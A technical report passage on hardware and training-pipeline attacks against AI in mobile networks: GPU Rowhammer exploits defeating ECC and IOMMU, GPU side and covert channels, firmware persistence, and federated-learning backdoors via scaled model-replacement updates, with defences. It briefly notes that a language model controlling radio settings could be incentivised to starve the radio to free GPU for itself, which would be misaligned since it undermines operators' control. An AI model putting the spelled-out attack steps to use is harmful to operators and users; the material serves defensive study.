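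GPUBreach worked even with the IOMMU on. The IOMMU restricts which parts of main memory the GPU can access, but the GPU must be able to write to the part where it exchanges data with its driver. The attack corrupted this data, which the driver used without checking, and this let the attacker use the driver to change other parts of the operating system's memory. The IOMMU didn't prevent these changes because it doesn't check the driver's own writes.

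In *GeForge*, Junpeng Wan and colleagues also attacked a consumer card, the RTX 3060, and report getting full access to its memory with a single bit flip. Tom's Hardware's *New GeForge and GDDRHammer attacks can fully infiltrate your system* gives totals of 1,171 flips on that card and 202 on an A6000. *GDDRHammer* is the broadest of these studies, with tests on 25 cards from two generations of NVIDIA GPUs.

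The Toronto group published a further attack, GPUThor, in August 2026. *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) compares the attack's flip rate with those of the earlier attacks. Each team reported its own count, so small differences between the earlier rates may not mean much.

| Attack | Flips per gigabyte on an A6000 | Error correction during the attack | IOMMU during the attack on the server | Main result |
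|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer, 2025 | 16 | Off | No attack on the server | Models reduced to guessing |
| GeForge, 2026 | 18 | Off | Off | Control of the GPU and server |
| GPUBreach, 2026 | 45 | Off | On | Stolen keys, altered library code, control of the server |
| GDDRHammer, 2026 | 758 | Off | Off | Control of the GPU and server |
| GPUThor, 2026 | 114,488 with error correction off | On | On or off, depending on the error | Crashes and control of the server |

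Root access is much worse for a training pipeline than one corrupted weight, because it puts the attacker in the same position as a container escape would.

These attacks can also matter on a single-tenant server. A malicious package like the fake torchtriton starts with the access rights of whoever installed it, and on a vulnerable card it could use Rowhammer to gain full access. An attacker would probably try easier methods first, since the database token may already be in settings that an ordinary user can read. Rowhammer is more useful against a server whose owner has set permissions carefully.

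### What error correction can fix

NVIDIA responded to GPUHammer in July 2025 by recommending error-correcting code (ECC). In a notice quoted in The Hacker News' *New GPUThor Rowhammer Defeats ECC on NVIDIA RTX A6000* (2026), the company pointed out that the Toronto group had tested the card with ECC off and found that turning it on solved the problem.

With ECC, the memory controller stores a few check bits alongside each block of data. Each check bit records whether a group of bits contains an odd or even number of ones. When the controller reads the block, it repeats these checks. The groups overlap so that, after a single flip, the failed checks give the position of the wrong bit in binary. One more check covers the whole block and indicates whether the number of flips is odd or even.

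Suppose a small block has seven bits, numbered 1 to 7.

| Bits that flip | Position from the failed checks | Number of flips | What the controller does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | Odd | Corrects bit 5 |
| 3 and 5 | 6 | Even | Reports an error it can't correct |
| 1, 3 and 5 | 7 | Odd | "Corrects" bit 7, so four bits are now wrong |

When several bits flip, their positions combine by binary addition without carrying. Positions 3 (011) and 5 (101) combine to give 6 (110), and including position 1 (001) gives 7 (111). Flips at positions 1, 3 and 5 therefore produce the same check results as a single flip at position 7, so the controller cannot distinguish the two cases.

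NVIDIA doesn't publish its error-correcting code, but the GPUThor experiments suggest that it protects each 16 bytes of data with one byte of check bits. In one case, as in the last row of the table, the GPU recorded three bit flips as an ordinary corrected error and changed a fourth bit.

ECC therefore fails only when at least two flips fall in the same 16 bytes. If *n* flips land at random among *N* blocks, the expected number of pairs in the same block is about n²/2N. Each bank of the RTX A5000, the most vulnerable card in the GPUThor tests, has about 4.2 million blocks. With ECC off, Lin and colleagues got an average of 23,597 flips per bank:

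23,597² / (2 × 4,194,304) ≈ 66

The measured average was about 77 pairs per bank, so chance explains most of the result. The number of pairs grows with the square of the number of flips, so an attack that causes more flips weakens ECC disproportionately. At GPUHammer's rate of 16 flips per gigabyte, the same formula gives about a 1 in 11,000 chance of even one pair anywhere on a 48 GB card. NVIDIA's advice was good in 2025, but it depended on flips remaining rare.

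In the GPUHammer tests on the A6000, ECC also slowed machine-learning programs by 3–10% and used about 6.5% of the memory. GPUBreach found two cloud providers that left ECC off by default on some cards, so an operator who rents one of these cards may have no protection even against the attacks of 2025.

### GPUThor with error correction on

GPUThor's gains came from hammering rows about 6.6 times as intensively as GPUHammer had. Lin and colleagues tested four workstation cards with GDDR6 memory, the RTX A4000, A4500, A5000 and A6000. With ECC off, they got between about 72,000 and 377,000 bit flips per gigabyte, while the strongest attack they cite on DDR4 memory reached about 550,000. Across the four cards, they found 387 pairs of flips that ECC could detect but not correct, and two groups of three that it could miss.

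With ECC off, GPUThor's extra bit flips also cut the time for a page-table attack on the A6000 from 21.9 hours with GPUHammer's method to 1.1 minutes.

The researchers could turn on ECC only for the A6000, which they owned, because the cloud provider that owned the other three cards didn't offer the option. On the A6000, hammering four banks caused 94 errors that ECC detected but couldn't correct, or about one an hour. It also caused one silent error, in which ECC treated three bit flips as a single flip.

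Each detected error stops every program on these cards until somebody resets the GPU. Lin and colleagues estimate that repeated attacks could put a cloud server out of action for about 5.5 hours a day. An xApp that relied on a model running there would get no forecasts during that time. Denial of service is probably the most practical use of GPUThor, because the attacker doesn't need to control where the bit flips land.

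The researchers also got root access with ECC on. After the silent error, the attacker's program kept running, and they took over the server even with the IOMMU on. They could also exploit some detected errors, because the GPU let programs run for about 10 milliseconds after it found an error. They took over the server in that time, but only with the IOMMU off.

Finding suitable cells took about four days, and the final attack took under two minutes. Of the 95 errors, 27 were suitable, including the silent one. The IOMMU would have blocked the demonstrated attack for the other 26, though a different attack might get around it.

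The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* (2026) reports that the takeover works on all four cards with ECC enabled, but Lin and colleagues demonstrated it on only one A6000. It might well work on the A5000, whose bits flip more easily, but that would need to be tested.

### NVIDIA's new advice

NVIDIA published another notice on 21 August 2026, according to The Next Web. According to OSG (2026), a consortium that shares computing resources for research, NVIDIA advises turning on both ECC and the IOMMU, watching for memory errors and unexpected resets, reviewing how users share GPUs, and using data-centre cards where security matters more. OSG adds that neither ECC alone nor a driver update will fully fix the problem.

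This advice is sensible. NVIDIA no longer relies on ECC alone, as it did in 2025, which is a partial concession. It also maintains that a properly configured IOMMU can block or substantially limit the route to the server. The experiments better support the weaker claim, because GPUBreach and the silent error in GPUThor both got through with the IOMMU on. Turning it on is still worthwhile, and the GPUThor paper notes that it is often off by default on Ubuntu, the operating system that AIMLFW's installation guide uses.

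GPUThor had no CVE number when OSG wrote its summary, so an operator who checks for known flaws by comparing an SBOM with the CVE catalogue would miss it. The operator would instead need a list of its GPU models and their memory types, which an SBOM doesn't normally include.

Monitoring may reveal an attack, because hammering a card with ECC on produces many corrected errors. But the A6000's count of these errors became unreliable after a few thousand, and a silent error looks the same as a corrected one. Engineers could also mistake an attack for a faulty card. After nine uncorrectable errors in one bank, which took less than 18 hours, the A6000 reported itself as eligible for replacement. If the operator replaced the card but left the malicious program on the server, the attack would start again.

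### Which chips, and who could attack them

In all of these tests, the attacker had to run code on the same GPU as the victim, so sending requests to KServe isn't enough. Likely sources of attack are another tenant on a shared card, a malicious package, or someone who can submit a training job. GPUHammer's method of damaging another tenant's model also requires both tenants' data to be in the same memory bank. GPUHammer states that NVIDIA's hardware partitioning and confidential-computing mode prevent this, but it doesn't test either.

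Most of the successful attacks were on workstation cards with GDDR6. The results for other memory are reassuring but limited.

| Memory or card | Result |
|---|---|
| Four RTX A-series workstation cards, GDDR6 | Flips on all four |
| RTX 3060, a consumer card | Flips |
| RTX 3080 laptop card, GDDR6 | No flips in the GPUHammer or GPUThor tests |
| Newer Ada-generation cards, including the L4 and L40 | No flips in the GPUThor tests |
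| A30 and A100 data-centre cards, HBM | No flips in the GPUThor test of the A30 or the GPUHammer test of the A100 |
| Cards with GDDR6X or GDDR7 | No flips, according to The Next Web |

GPUThor tested only one gigabyte of memory on each of the other cards. The defenses built into memory chips can also differ between cards, so an attack designed for one card may fail on another even if both have weak cells. GPUHammer found eight bit flips on the A6000 in 2025, and a year later GPUThor found more than 14,000 per bank on the same model. Later attacks could also flip bits on cards where none have been found so far.

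Rowhammer can flip bits in high-bandwidth memory (HBM). GPUHammer cites laboratory tests in which dedicated equipment did this in HBM2 chips after about 20,000 row activations. That equipment controls the chip directly, whereas a program on a GPU has to work through the GPU's memory controller and the chip's defences. Some newer memory, including HBM3 and GDDR7, also has error-correcting code (ECC) inside the chip. This would correct single flips and hide them from an experimenter, but several flips together could still defeat it.

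The Next Web raises the possibility that GPUThor's takeover could work on the A100. The A100 uses a similar kind of ECC, so three bit flips in one block could go undetected there too, but none of these experiments flipped a bit on an A100. Data-centre cards from the A100 onward also confine a detected error to the affected program, which would make it harder for an attacker to crash other tenants' work.

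AIMLFW's sample model doesn't need a GPU, so the GPU attacks don't apply to it. But researchers have also demonstrated Rowhammer attacks on ordinary server memory, in DDR3 and DDR4 servers with ECC. As with the GPU attacks, an attacker would have to run code on the same machine.

None of the GPU experiments used a model from a communication network. The evidence that a bit flip can change stored numbers applies to any model on the same card, because traffic forecasters and image classifiers are stored in memory the same way. The effect on a communication network's behaviour is much less certain, because it depends on the model and on any checks between the forecast and the action.

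### Data left in GPU memory

A program can also steal data from a GPU without flipping any bits if the GPU doesn't clear its memory between programs. WG11 lists such leftover data as a threat to the O-Cloud.

In January 2024, Tyler Sorensen and Heidy Khlaaf described LeftoverLocals, a flaw in some GPUs from AMD, Apple, Qualcomm and Imagination. The GPUs didn't clear a small, fast memory that programs use for intermediate results. Sorensen and Khlaaf ran a language model on an AMD card and used a second program to read the data the model left in this memory. They recovered about 181 MB for each question, enough to reconstruct the model's answers closely. They didn't find the flaw in the NVIDIA cards they tested.

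For network models, this flaw may matter more on phones than on servers, since many phones contain Apple or Qualcomm GPUs. If a phone runs half of a channel-feedback model or takes part in federated learning, a malicious app could in principle read some of the values the model is processing. This risk is inferred from the language-model test, and several manufacturers have since released fixes. The flaw lets an attacker read data but not change it, so it enables only theft.

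### Attacks on server firmware

Firmware is the software built into a server's components. Some of it starts before the operating system and has more control over the machine. Most servers have a baseboard management controller, a small separate computer that administrators use to restart the server or reinstall its software remotely. An attacker who takes over this controller can do the same things. If they also change its firmware, the change can survive reinstalling the operating system or replacing the disk.

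Eclypsium, a company that sells firmware-security products, tested this on IBM's cloud and published the results in 2019. Its researchers rented a whole physical server, made a harmless change to the controller's firmware and added a user account. They returned the server and later rented it again. The extra account was gone, but the changed firmware remained. IBM responded by rewriting the firmware between customers.

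An operator that rents physical servers for training could inherit a previous customer's malicious firmware in this way. Encrypting the disk or installing a clean copy of AIMLFW wouldn't remove it. The operator can ask what the provider does to the firmware between customers, but would find the answer hard to check.

Attackers have already used at least one flaw of this kind outside the laboratory. In March 2025, Eclypsium disclosed CVE-2024-54085, which let an attacker bypass the login on management controllers that run AMI's MegaRAC software, used by several server manufacturers. The flaw had the maximum severity score of 10. In June 2025, the US cybersecurity agency CISA added it to its list of flaws that attackers are exploiting, but didn't say who the victims were.

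Eclypsium's 2026 demonstration with NVIDIA also comes from a vendor that benefits if customers worry about firmware. The CISA listing is stronger evidence of danger because it depends on reports of real attacks. Neither the IBM test nor the AMI flaw involved a trained model, but an attacker who controlled the server would have a way to reach one.

Management controllers normally belong on a separate network that only administrators can reach. This separation would stop most outsiders from exploiting a flaw like the one in MegaRAC. It is harder to set up at hundreds of small edge sites than in one data centre, and a controller left on the ordinary network could expose a server even if its operating system and AI software are fully up to date.

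## Measurements of base stations and AI jobs sharing a GPU

Every Rowhammer attack on a GPU described so far needed the attacker's code to run on the same card as the victim's. An operator can usually prevent this by keeping outsiders off its servers. AI-RAN could make such sharing normal, because the operator might rent out part of the GPU that processes its radio signals. Several teams built shared systems of this kind in 2026 and measured whether radio processing kept up. None tested a malicious tenant, but some of their results suggest what one could do.

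### Why operators want to share

Operators size base-station GPUs for the busiest hour, so much of the capacity is idle for the rest of the day (Altarazi and Abdel-Rahman, *Stochastic AI Model Placement for AI-and-RAN Coexistence in 6G Networks*, 2026). Xue, Wang and colleagues replayed traffic from six urban and suburban cell sites on a DGX Spark, a small NVIDIA computer, and found that about 85% of the GPU's cores were free even when the busiest site was at its peak (*WEAVER*, 2026).

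That test used the GPU only for error-correction decoding, the step in receiving a signal that takes the most computation. A GPU that does more of the radio processing has less capacity left for AI jobs. In *Beaver*, Yao, Qi and colleagues (2026) ran the whole receiving process on an H200, a data-centre GPU. Twenty heavily loaded cells needed 72 of its 132 cores.

Xue and colleagues also estimate that if operators installed one GPU server for every 20 of the world's approximately 20 million cells, they would have a million servers, or roughly a quarter of the GPU computing power now deployed worldwide. This assumes that every cell is served by a GPU, which is a long way off.

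In an interview reported by de Looper (2026) in *1Finity*, Rob Hughes of the company 1Finity argues that better radio performance won't pay for AI-RAN by itself, so operators should sell idle computing to businesses. An operator may know very little about what a customer's program does, whereas it knows what its own traffic forecaster does.

By late 2026, GPU sharing had reached trials and early products, but standards lagged behind. SoftBank has announced AITRAS, a system meant to run radio and AI work for several tenants on the same GPUs. Kundu and colleagues split one GPU in a GH200 server (which combines NVIDIA CPUs and GPUs), giving up to 40% to a 5G cell and the rest to a chatbot. *ScaleRAN* (2026), by Hamard, Leguay and colleagues at Nokia, describes the O-RAN Alliance's requirements for sharing GPUs in the O-Cloud as an early draft.

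### Three ways to divide a GPU

An NVIDIA GPU has dozens of streaming multiprocessors, roughly equivalent to the cores of an ordinary processor. They share a cache and the GPU's main memory. Programs send work to the GPU as a series of tasks, and the GPU normally can't interrupt a task once it has started.

Multi-Instance GPU (MIG) divides a GPU into a few partitions of fixed sizes, each with its own cores and its own share of the memory. Multi-Process Service (MPS) lets several programs run at once and limits how many cores each can use. Green Contexts divide the cores into separate groups within one program, and software can switch between prepared groups very quickly. Two programs can use Green Contexts together if they run under MPS, as they do in ScaleRAN.

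| | MIG | MPS | Green Contexts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cores | Separate | Limited for each program | Separate |
| Cache and memory bandwidth | Mostly separate | Shared | Shared |
| Memory contents | Separate areas of memory | Separate addresses in the same memory | Shared within a program |
| Faults | Contained | A serious fault can stop other programs | Shared within a program |
| Time to change the split | About 1 to 7 seconds | About 0.3 to 0.6 seconds | Microseconds |

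The last row matters because radio traffic changes so quickly. A 5G base station often works in slots of 0.5 milliseconds, or 2,000 a second. Xue and colleagues give reconfiguration times of about 0.3 seconds for MPS and 7 seconds for MIG:

0.3 s ÷ 0.0005 s = 600 slots

7 s ÷ 0.0005 s = 14,000 slots

Yao and colleagues measured reconfiguration times of 564 milliseconds for MPS and 1.06 seconds for MIG, or 1,128 and 2,120 slots of 0.5 milliseconds each. It's unclear why the MIG figures differ so much, but either is far too long to keep up with changes in traffic. The GPU can't process radio signals while it is being reconfigured, so a CPU would have to take over.

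Creating a Green Context on an H200 takes about 1.6 milliseconds, so Yao and colleagues create all 17 possible GPU splits when the system starts. Switching between them then takes 1.8 microseconds. Weaver and ScaleRAN also create their splits in advance.

An operator could instead fix the MIG split, but choosing its size is difficult. In Altarazi and Abdel-Rahman's planning model, which uses published capacity figures, reserving enough for the average radio load left the radio short of computing power in 24% to 47% of the intervals. Reserving more can leave much less capacity to sell, because MIG partition sizes increase in coarse steps. If the radio needs slightly more than the largest partial partition, the operator has to give it the whole GPU and has nothing left to sell.

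### Can the radio keep its deadlines?

An ordinary AI job can bring down a cell if the GPU they share is not partitioned. In *Eunoia*, Wu, Milenković and colleagues (2026) ran a 70-billion-parameter language model on the same GH200 as a live test cell with four emulated phones. The language model took most of the cores, radio processing missed its 3-millisecond deadline, and the radio stalled at 120 seconds.

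Xia, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Control-Compute Governance in Agentic AI-RAN*, found a similar problem with much less traffic. A single 5G module sent 1 megabit per second to a base station running on a DGX Spark, which also held a 7-billion-parameter language model. The base station took about 175 microseconds to decode while the model was idle and about 1.4 milliseconds while the model was working. The share of decoding times under half a millisecond fell from 99.9% to 6.9%.

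The language model in that test was working on radio-control decisions, as a model in an xApp might. This creates an incentive for the model to choose settings that give the radio less work, because that would leave more of the GPU for itself. Xia and colleagues propose that the base station check each decision's effect on computing before carrying it out, and that the model be unable to relax the operator's requirements. In a simulation based on their measurements, managing the GPU this way cut the share of late slots from as much as 20.7% to below 0.9%, under a more generous limit of 2 milliseconds.

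Weaver protects the radio by changing how the base station schedules phones. It lets short bursts of data wait briefly in the phones, so the number of cores the radio needs changes less often. In two ten-minute tests with four simulated phones, the number of changes fell from 435 to 89 in one and from 744 to 187 in the other. The base station met 99.8% of its deadlines for responding to phones' data, the same as with the ordinary scheduler.

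The steadier split also helps the AI job. A synthetic training task on the same GPU reached about 1.4 trillion operations per second, compared with 0.5 and 0.8 trillion without the smoothing. Xue and colleagues also trained a shortened version of the language model OPT-13B on an L40S, a data-centre card, while replaying recorded radio demand. Training used 83% of the spare capacity and processed 4,088 tokens (pieces of text) per second. In 0.6% of cases, it was still occupying cores that the radio needed. On eight such cards in different cities, training ran 2.1 to 3.7 times as fast as with the best earlier system, but these cards also replayed recorded demand instead of serving live cells.

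ScaleRAN predicts how long the next slot will take to decode and gives the radio just enough cores. On a DGX Spark with simulated traffic, its best method met 99.96% of half-millisecond deadlines, but the result depended on the AI job sharing the GPU. An image-recognition model that took 6.39 milliseconds per run had little effect on deadlines, probably because it left some of its cores free. Wide neural networks whose tasks filled their cores for longer than a slot caused many more missed deadlines, because the GPU couldn't take the cores back in time.

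Eunoia also predicts the radio's needs, but for the whole physical layer and for many cells at once. With up to 27 emulated cells running beside an 8-billion-parameter language model, it kept at least 99% of uplink processing times under 3 milliseconds. The language model responded faster than under a fixed split that favoured the radio.

### The problem of memory bandwidth

Most of these systems divide the GPU's cores between the radio and the AI job but leave memory bandwidth shared. Yao and colleagues tested whether separate cores are enough to protect the radio, using Green Contexts to divide the cores of an H200. The radio missed no deadlines alongside a job that only did arithmetic, but missed up to 99.8% of them alongside jobs that constantly read from memory.

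One of those jobs was a program designed to flood the memory, but ordinary work could disrupt the radio just as much. Serving the language model Llama-3.3-70B made the radio miss 93% of its deadlines when 13 cells were busy. Large language models repeatedly read their weights from memory as they produce text, so they compete with the radio for memory access even when the two run on separate cores.

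Small network models disrupt a base station on the same GPU much less than large AI jobs do. In a test with MPS, a forecasting network that used 0.6 gigabytes per second of memory bandwidth caused no missed deadlines, while a matrix calculation typical of language models used 3,648 gigabytes per second and made the base station miss 99.98% of its deadlines. Missed deadlines are therefore probably not a concern for an operator that runs only models like AIMLFW's traffic forecaster beside the radio, but they become one with the larger jobs that customers would pay for.

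Xue and colleagues describe radio decoding as limited by memory bandwidth, whereas Yao and colleagues found that the radio used less than 10% of the available bandwidth. Much of this difference comes from the hardware. The H200 can move 4,800 gigabytes per second and the DGX Spark only 273, so the same traffic takes up a much larger share of the smaller machine's bandwidth. A tenant that saturates the memory bandwidth might therefore do more damage at a small cell site than in a data centre.

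Yao and colleagues' system, Beaver, adds a signal shared by the radio and the AI job. The radio sets the signal when it needs the memory, and the AI job checks the signal and waits if it is set. This cut missed deadlines to below 0.1%, while Llama-3.3-70B kept 74% of its normal speed.

| System | GPU | Radio load | Deadline | Met | AI result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaver | DGX Spark | Four simulated phones | Timely response to phones' data | 99.8% | 1.4 trillion operations per second |
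| ScaleRAN | DGX Spark | Simulated decoding | 0.5 ms | 99.96% | Depends heavily on the AI job |
| Eunoia | GH200 | Up to 27 emulated cells | 3 ms | At least 99% | Faster than a fixed split that favours the radio |
| Beaver | H200 | 13 busy emulated cells | 1.5 ms | Over 99.9% | 74% of normal speed |

The systems can't be ranked by these percentages, because their deadlines and workloads differ so much. At 2,000 slots a second, even 99.96% means about 0.8 late slots every second, and 99% would mean 20 if every slot carried data from phones. A late slot usually requires only a retransmission, but if many occur close together, phones can lose their connection to the cell.

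### Starving the radio on purpose

The AI jobs in these tests slowed the radio by accident, and most of the protections work only if the jobs cooperate. In ScaleRAN, the AI program has to call a library that moves it to a smaller group of cores. A malicious program could skip the call, or keep its cores busy with one very long task. Beaver rewrites the tenant's compiled code so that the code checks the signal. A tenant who could run unmodified code could ignore the signal and flood the memory.

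Xue and colleagues designed Weaver on the assumption that one operator controls both the radio and the training software, while customers supply only models and data. They leave stronger isolation for customers' own programs to future work. The assumption is reasonable for a first system, but some model files can run code when they load, so a customer might still get a program onto the GPU.

Nobody has shown that a hostile tenant can take down a commercial cell this way. The attack seems likely to work on the prototypes, because an ordinary language-model workload made the radio miss 93% of its deadlines. It wouldn't require a software flaw, and the operator might mistake the attacker for a badly behaved customer.

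MIG should prevent most interference between tenants, because the hardware enforces each tenant's share of the memory bandwidth as well as the cores. *SLA-Aware Distributed LLM Inference Across Device-RAN-Cloud* (2026) describes a GH200 testbed that runs the radio and the language models in separate MIG partitions. For customers an operator doesn't trust, a fixed MIG partition looks like the better choice, even though it wastes capacity. The faster methods suit the operator's own jobs.

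### Spying through a shared GPU

A hostile tenant might instead want to know how busy the cell is, and in ScaleRAN it may not need an attack to find out. The radio container writes a report for every slot to memory it shares with the AI container, and the report can include the number of active phones. A second shared area holds the number of the current split. A malicious job could probably read the reports, and it might be able to change the split too. Hamard and colleagues didn't test this, and a finished product could avoid it by giving the AI job a separate, read-only copy of the split number.

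Tenants can also learn about each other through the hardware they share. In a side channel, a spy program works out what another program is doing from that program's effect on the hardware. In a covert channel, two programs use the same kind of effect to pass messages secretly.

Nazaraliyev, Zhang and Abu-Ghazaleh (2026), in *PAGE404*, found both kinds between MIG partitions on the GH200, the chip in several of the radio testbeds. When a GH200's GPU keeps reading a block of data from the main processor's memory, the system moves the block into GPU memory. By default this happens after 256 reads. The chip has a limited pool of counters for these reads, and all the MIG partitions share it. A spy can use the pool like this:

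1. It reads one of its own blocks 254 times and stops.
2. It waits. If the other tenant reads hundreds of different blocks, their counters push out the spy's.
3. It reads its block twice more. If the block moves, the counter survived and the neighbour was probably quiet. If it doesn't, the neighbour was busy.

A second channel uses delays in the GPU driver, which all the containers share. The researchers used it to identify, with roughly 90% accuracy, which language model a neighbouring container was running, and to estimate the length of the model's input with an average error of 4.6 tokens.

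Used as a covert channel, the counters carried about 8,500 bits per second with 1.5% errors, which is slow, but network models can be small. A malicious program that already had access to a 100-kilobyte model could send it to another tenant in about a minute and a half, ignoring errors. A 14-gigabyte language model would take about five months.

NVIDIA acknowledged the findings but doesn't consider them a security issue. It says the leaked information is coarse and that untrusted tenants don't share the link between the chips. Nazaraliyev and colleagues reply that their attacks don't require tenants to share that link. NVIDIA's first point is fair for many uses, since knowing that a neighbour is busy reveals much less than reading its data. But the tests show that MIG partitions can leak some information about each other.

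Their targets were language models and general computing programs, so it is an inference that the method could measure a cell's load. The counters would reveal less about radio software that keeps its data in GPU memory. Anyone near a cell can already measure its load with a radio receiver, but a tenant could do so remotely, possibly at hundreds of sites.

The 2024 survey *Confidential Computing on Heterogeneous CPU-GPU Systems* cites earlier work that found a covert channel between MIG partitions through a shared cache of memory addresses. *Dissecting the GPU Load/Store Unit and Exposing Its Security Risks* (2026) reports covert channels between two MPS programs on V100, A100 and H100 GPUs, with more capacity on the newer chips. The MPS channels rely on circuits inside each core, so running the programs on separate cores should block them.

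### Could Rowhammer reach a cell site?

To corrupt the radio's memory with Rowhammer, an attacker would need permission to run code on the GPU, memory chips whose bits flip, and useful data close to the flipped bits. Selling spare computing capacity to customers who run their own programs would give them that permission.

The second is much less certain. The successful attacks were mostly on workstation cards with GDDR6 memory, and the radio prototypes used other hardware.

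| GPU in the radio tests | Memory | Rowhammer evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | HBM2 | No flips on an A100, though laboratory equipment has flipped bits in HBM2 chips |
| GH200 | HBM3 | Not tested in the GPU attacks |
| H200 | HBM3e | Not tested in the GPU attacks |
| DGX Spark | LPDDR5X | Not tested in the GPU attacks |

The L40S that Weaver used for training belongs to the same generation as the L40, on which GPUThor caused no bit flips. The DGX Spark may be worth testing first, because its memory belongs to a family made for phones, and an older member of that family flipped bits after unusually few row openings. That result is only weak evidence about the newer chips, which may have better defences.

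The risk of a Rowhammer attack on the radio's data depends on how the GPU is partitioned. With MPS or Green Contexts, the radio and the tenant use the same memory, so their data could end up in neighbouring rows. MIG gives them separate areas, which should make the radio's data much harder to reach, but the Rowhammer studies didn't test that protection.

If an attack did work, a flipped bit in the incoming signal would probably matter little, because the base station replaces that data within milliseconds and checks what it decodes for errors. Program code, settings and model weights stay in memory much longer. Xue and colleagues suggest a quick check for work done on shared GPUs, which compares each matrix multiplication with a smaller calculation on randomly chosen numbers. The check would catch a wrong product but miss a weight that had flipped before the multiplication, because both calculations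 would use the bad weight.

All of this is inference, since none of the Rowhammer studies attacked a GPU that was also processing radio signals. The cards that operators eventually install at cell sites may also use different memory from these test machines.

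## Experiments on training across phones, edge servers and different chips

In federated learning, an attacker may need only a phone, because phones send the server changes to the model, whereas a hostile tenant must first get a program onto the operator's GPU. Since 2018, researchers have measured how much a few dishonest participants can alter a shared model. Most of these experiments used images or text, but several used traffic records or attack logs from communication networks.

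### How federated learning works

Training proceeds in rounds:

1. A server sends the current model to a set of participants, which may be phones, edge servers or base stations.
2. Each participant trains the model a little further on its own data.
3. It sends back an update, which is the difference between its new weights and the ones it received.
4. The server averages the updates, adds the result to the model and starts the next round.

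Sun, Kairouz and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?*, write the averaging step like this, where w is a weight in the current model, Δ is a participant's update and n is the number of records it trained on:

new w = w + η × (n₁Δ₁ + n₂Δ₂ + … + nₘΔₘ) / (n₁ + n₂ + … + nₘ)

The server sets η, which controls how much of the average it applies. Suppose η is 1 and two base stations take part. One has 300 records and its update would raise a weight by 0.10, and the other has 100 records and its update would lower the same weight by 0.02. The weight rises by (300 × 0.10 − 100 × 0.02) / 400 = 0.07.

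In O-RAN, the averaging can happen in two stages. Liang and Zhang describe a design in which base stations train locally, the near-real-time RIC combines their updates, and the non-real-time RIC combines the results from many sites. When phones do the training, the server can collect updates from only a small fraction of them at a time. Sun and colleagues suggest that a realistic population is 10 million phones or more, with 100 to 1,000 taking part in each round.

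*Trustworthy, Explainable, and Sustainable Decentralized Intelligence for 6G Networks* (Perin, Rossi and colleagues, 2026) describes decentralised training without a server, in which each node averages its model with those of its neighbours. This removes a single point of failure, but each node must then check its neighbours' updates itself.

### Replacing the whole model

An attacker who follows the training procedure but uses false data has little influence, because averaging dilutes one update among many. But the averaging formula doesn't limit the size of an update. *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues, 2018) shows that an attacker can use an oversized update to replace the shared model in a single round.

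Take 100 participants with equal amounts of data, and η = 1. A weight is currently 0.50, and the attacker has trained a backdoored model in which it is 0.80. The attacker wants a change of 0.30, so it multiplies this by 100 and sends an update of 30. If training has nearly finished, the 99 honest updates are close to zero, and the server calculates:

0.50 + (30 + 99 × 0) / 100 = 0.80

The attacker does the same for every weight, and the shared model becomes the attacker's model. The replacement is less exact early in training because the honest updates are larger. When participants hold different amounts of data, *Attack of the Tails* (2020) gives the factor as the total number of records divided by the attacker's own, so a participant with a tenth of the data needs to multiply by only 10. If the server doesn't check the record counts that participants report, an attacker could also exaggerate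 its own.

Bagdasaryan and colleagues tested this on an image classifier with 100 participants, of whom the server chose ten per round. The attacker wanted certain cars, such as green ones, classified as birds. After one attack by one participant, the model made this mistake almost 100% of the time, and its accuracy on other images didn't change. The backdoor then faded as honest participants kept training.

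They also trained a word predictor on posts by about 80,000 Reddit users. Controlling eight of those users was enough to make the model suggest the attacker's word half the time. In a traffic forecaster, a similar backdoor might predict no traffic in a cell whenever the byte counts follow an unusual pattern.

### Limiting the size of updates

The simplest reply is norm clipping. The server measures the overall size, or norm, of each update and shrinks any that exceeds a limit M:

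Δ becomes Δ / max(1, size of Δ / M)

With a limit of 0.3 in the example above, the server reduces the attacker's value from 30 to 0.3, which moves the weight by only 0.003. The attacker would have to take part in 100 rounds to get the change it wanted, and the honest participants would meanwhile be pulling the weight back.

Sun and colleagues tested clipping, which limits the size of each update, on handwritten digits from 3,383 people, with 30 participants per round. One participant in each round was an attacker who knew the limit and trained a backdoor to fit within it. In most rounds, 90% of honest updates had a size below 2. A limit of 3 stopped the attack with almost no loss of accuracy on the main task. A limit of 5 didn't stop it on its own, but adding a little random noise to the updates helped.

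Clipping works less well on some other models. *Local and Central Differential Privacy for Robustness and Privacy in Federated Learning* (2020) reports that clipping cut a backdoor's success from 90% to 26% on an image classifier, but only to between 60% and 70% on three word-prediction backdoors. The right clipping limit depends on the size of honest updates, so an operator would have to measure these for each network model before setting it.

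### Filtering out unusual updates

Robust aggregation replaces the average with a calculation that is less sensitive to extreme values. For example, if five base stations send updates of 0.01, 0.02, 0.02, 0.03 and 30 for one weight, the 30 shifts the result less than it would shift the average.

| Rule | What the server does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Average | Adds the updates and divides by five | 6.016 |
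| Median | Takes the middle value | 0.02 |
| Trimmed mean | Drops the highest and lowest, then averages the rest | 0.023 |
| Krum | Picks the participant whose whole update is closest to the others' | 0.02 |

Other rules use more information. FLTrust compares each update with one that the server trains on a small trusted dataset. Bulyan selects a group of similar updates and then trims the extreme values within it.

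Rules that rely on the majority work only if most participants are honest. *Compression Footprints as Security Signals for Model-Poisoning Defense in Federated Learning* (2026) states that once attackers are the majority, the server treats their behaviour as normal.

Updates can reveal something about the data used to compute them, so many systems protect privacy with secure aggregation, a cryptographic method that shows the server only the sum of the updates. Liang and Zhang note that this also stops the server from inspecting individual updates for poisoning. A participant could prove cryptographically that its update is within the size limit, but in 2019 Sun and colleagues described doing this efficiently as an open research problem.

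### Why mixed devices make filtering harder

Suppose instead that the fifth base station is honest but sends an update of 0.30 because it stands next to a football stadium. The median is still 0.02, so the model never learns about match days. *ProDiGy* (2025) notes that severe differences in data can look like an attack and damage a model even when every participant is honest.

Loosening the filter to admit the stadium's update would also admit an attacker who sends 0.30. Careful attackers can stay inside the natural spread of honest updates and push slightly in the same direction every round. *Delayed Momentum Aggregation* (2025) explains that these small pushes add up, so a robust rule applied to each round separately isn't enough.

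Researchers address this problem in two main ways. Participants can send a running average of their recent updates, which removes some of the random variation an attacker could hide in. The server can also average updates in small groups before filtering them, so the stadium's update is mixed with its neighbours' and no longer stands out. Attackers' updates get mixed in too, so this works only when there are few attackers.

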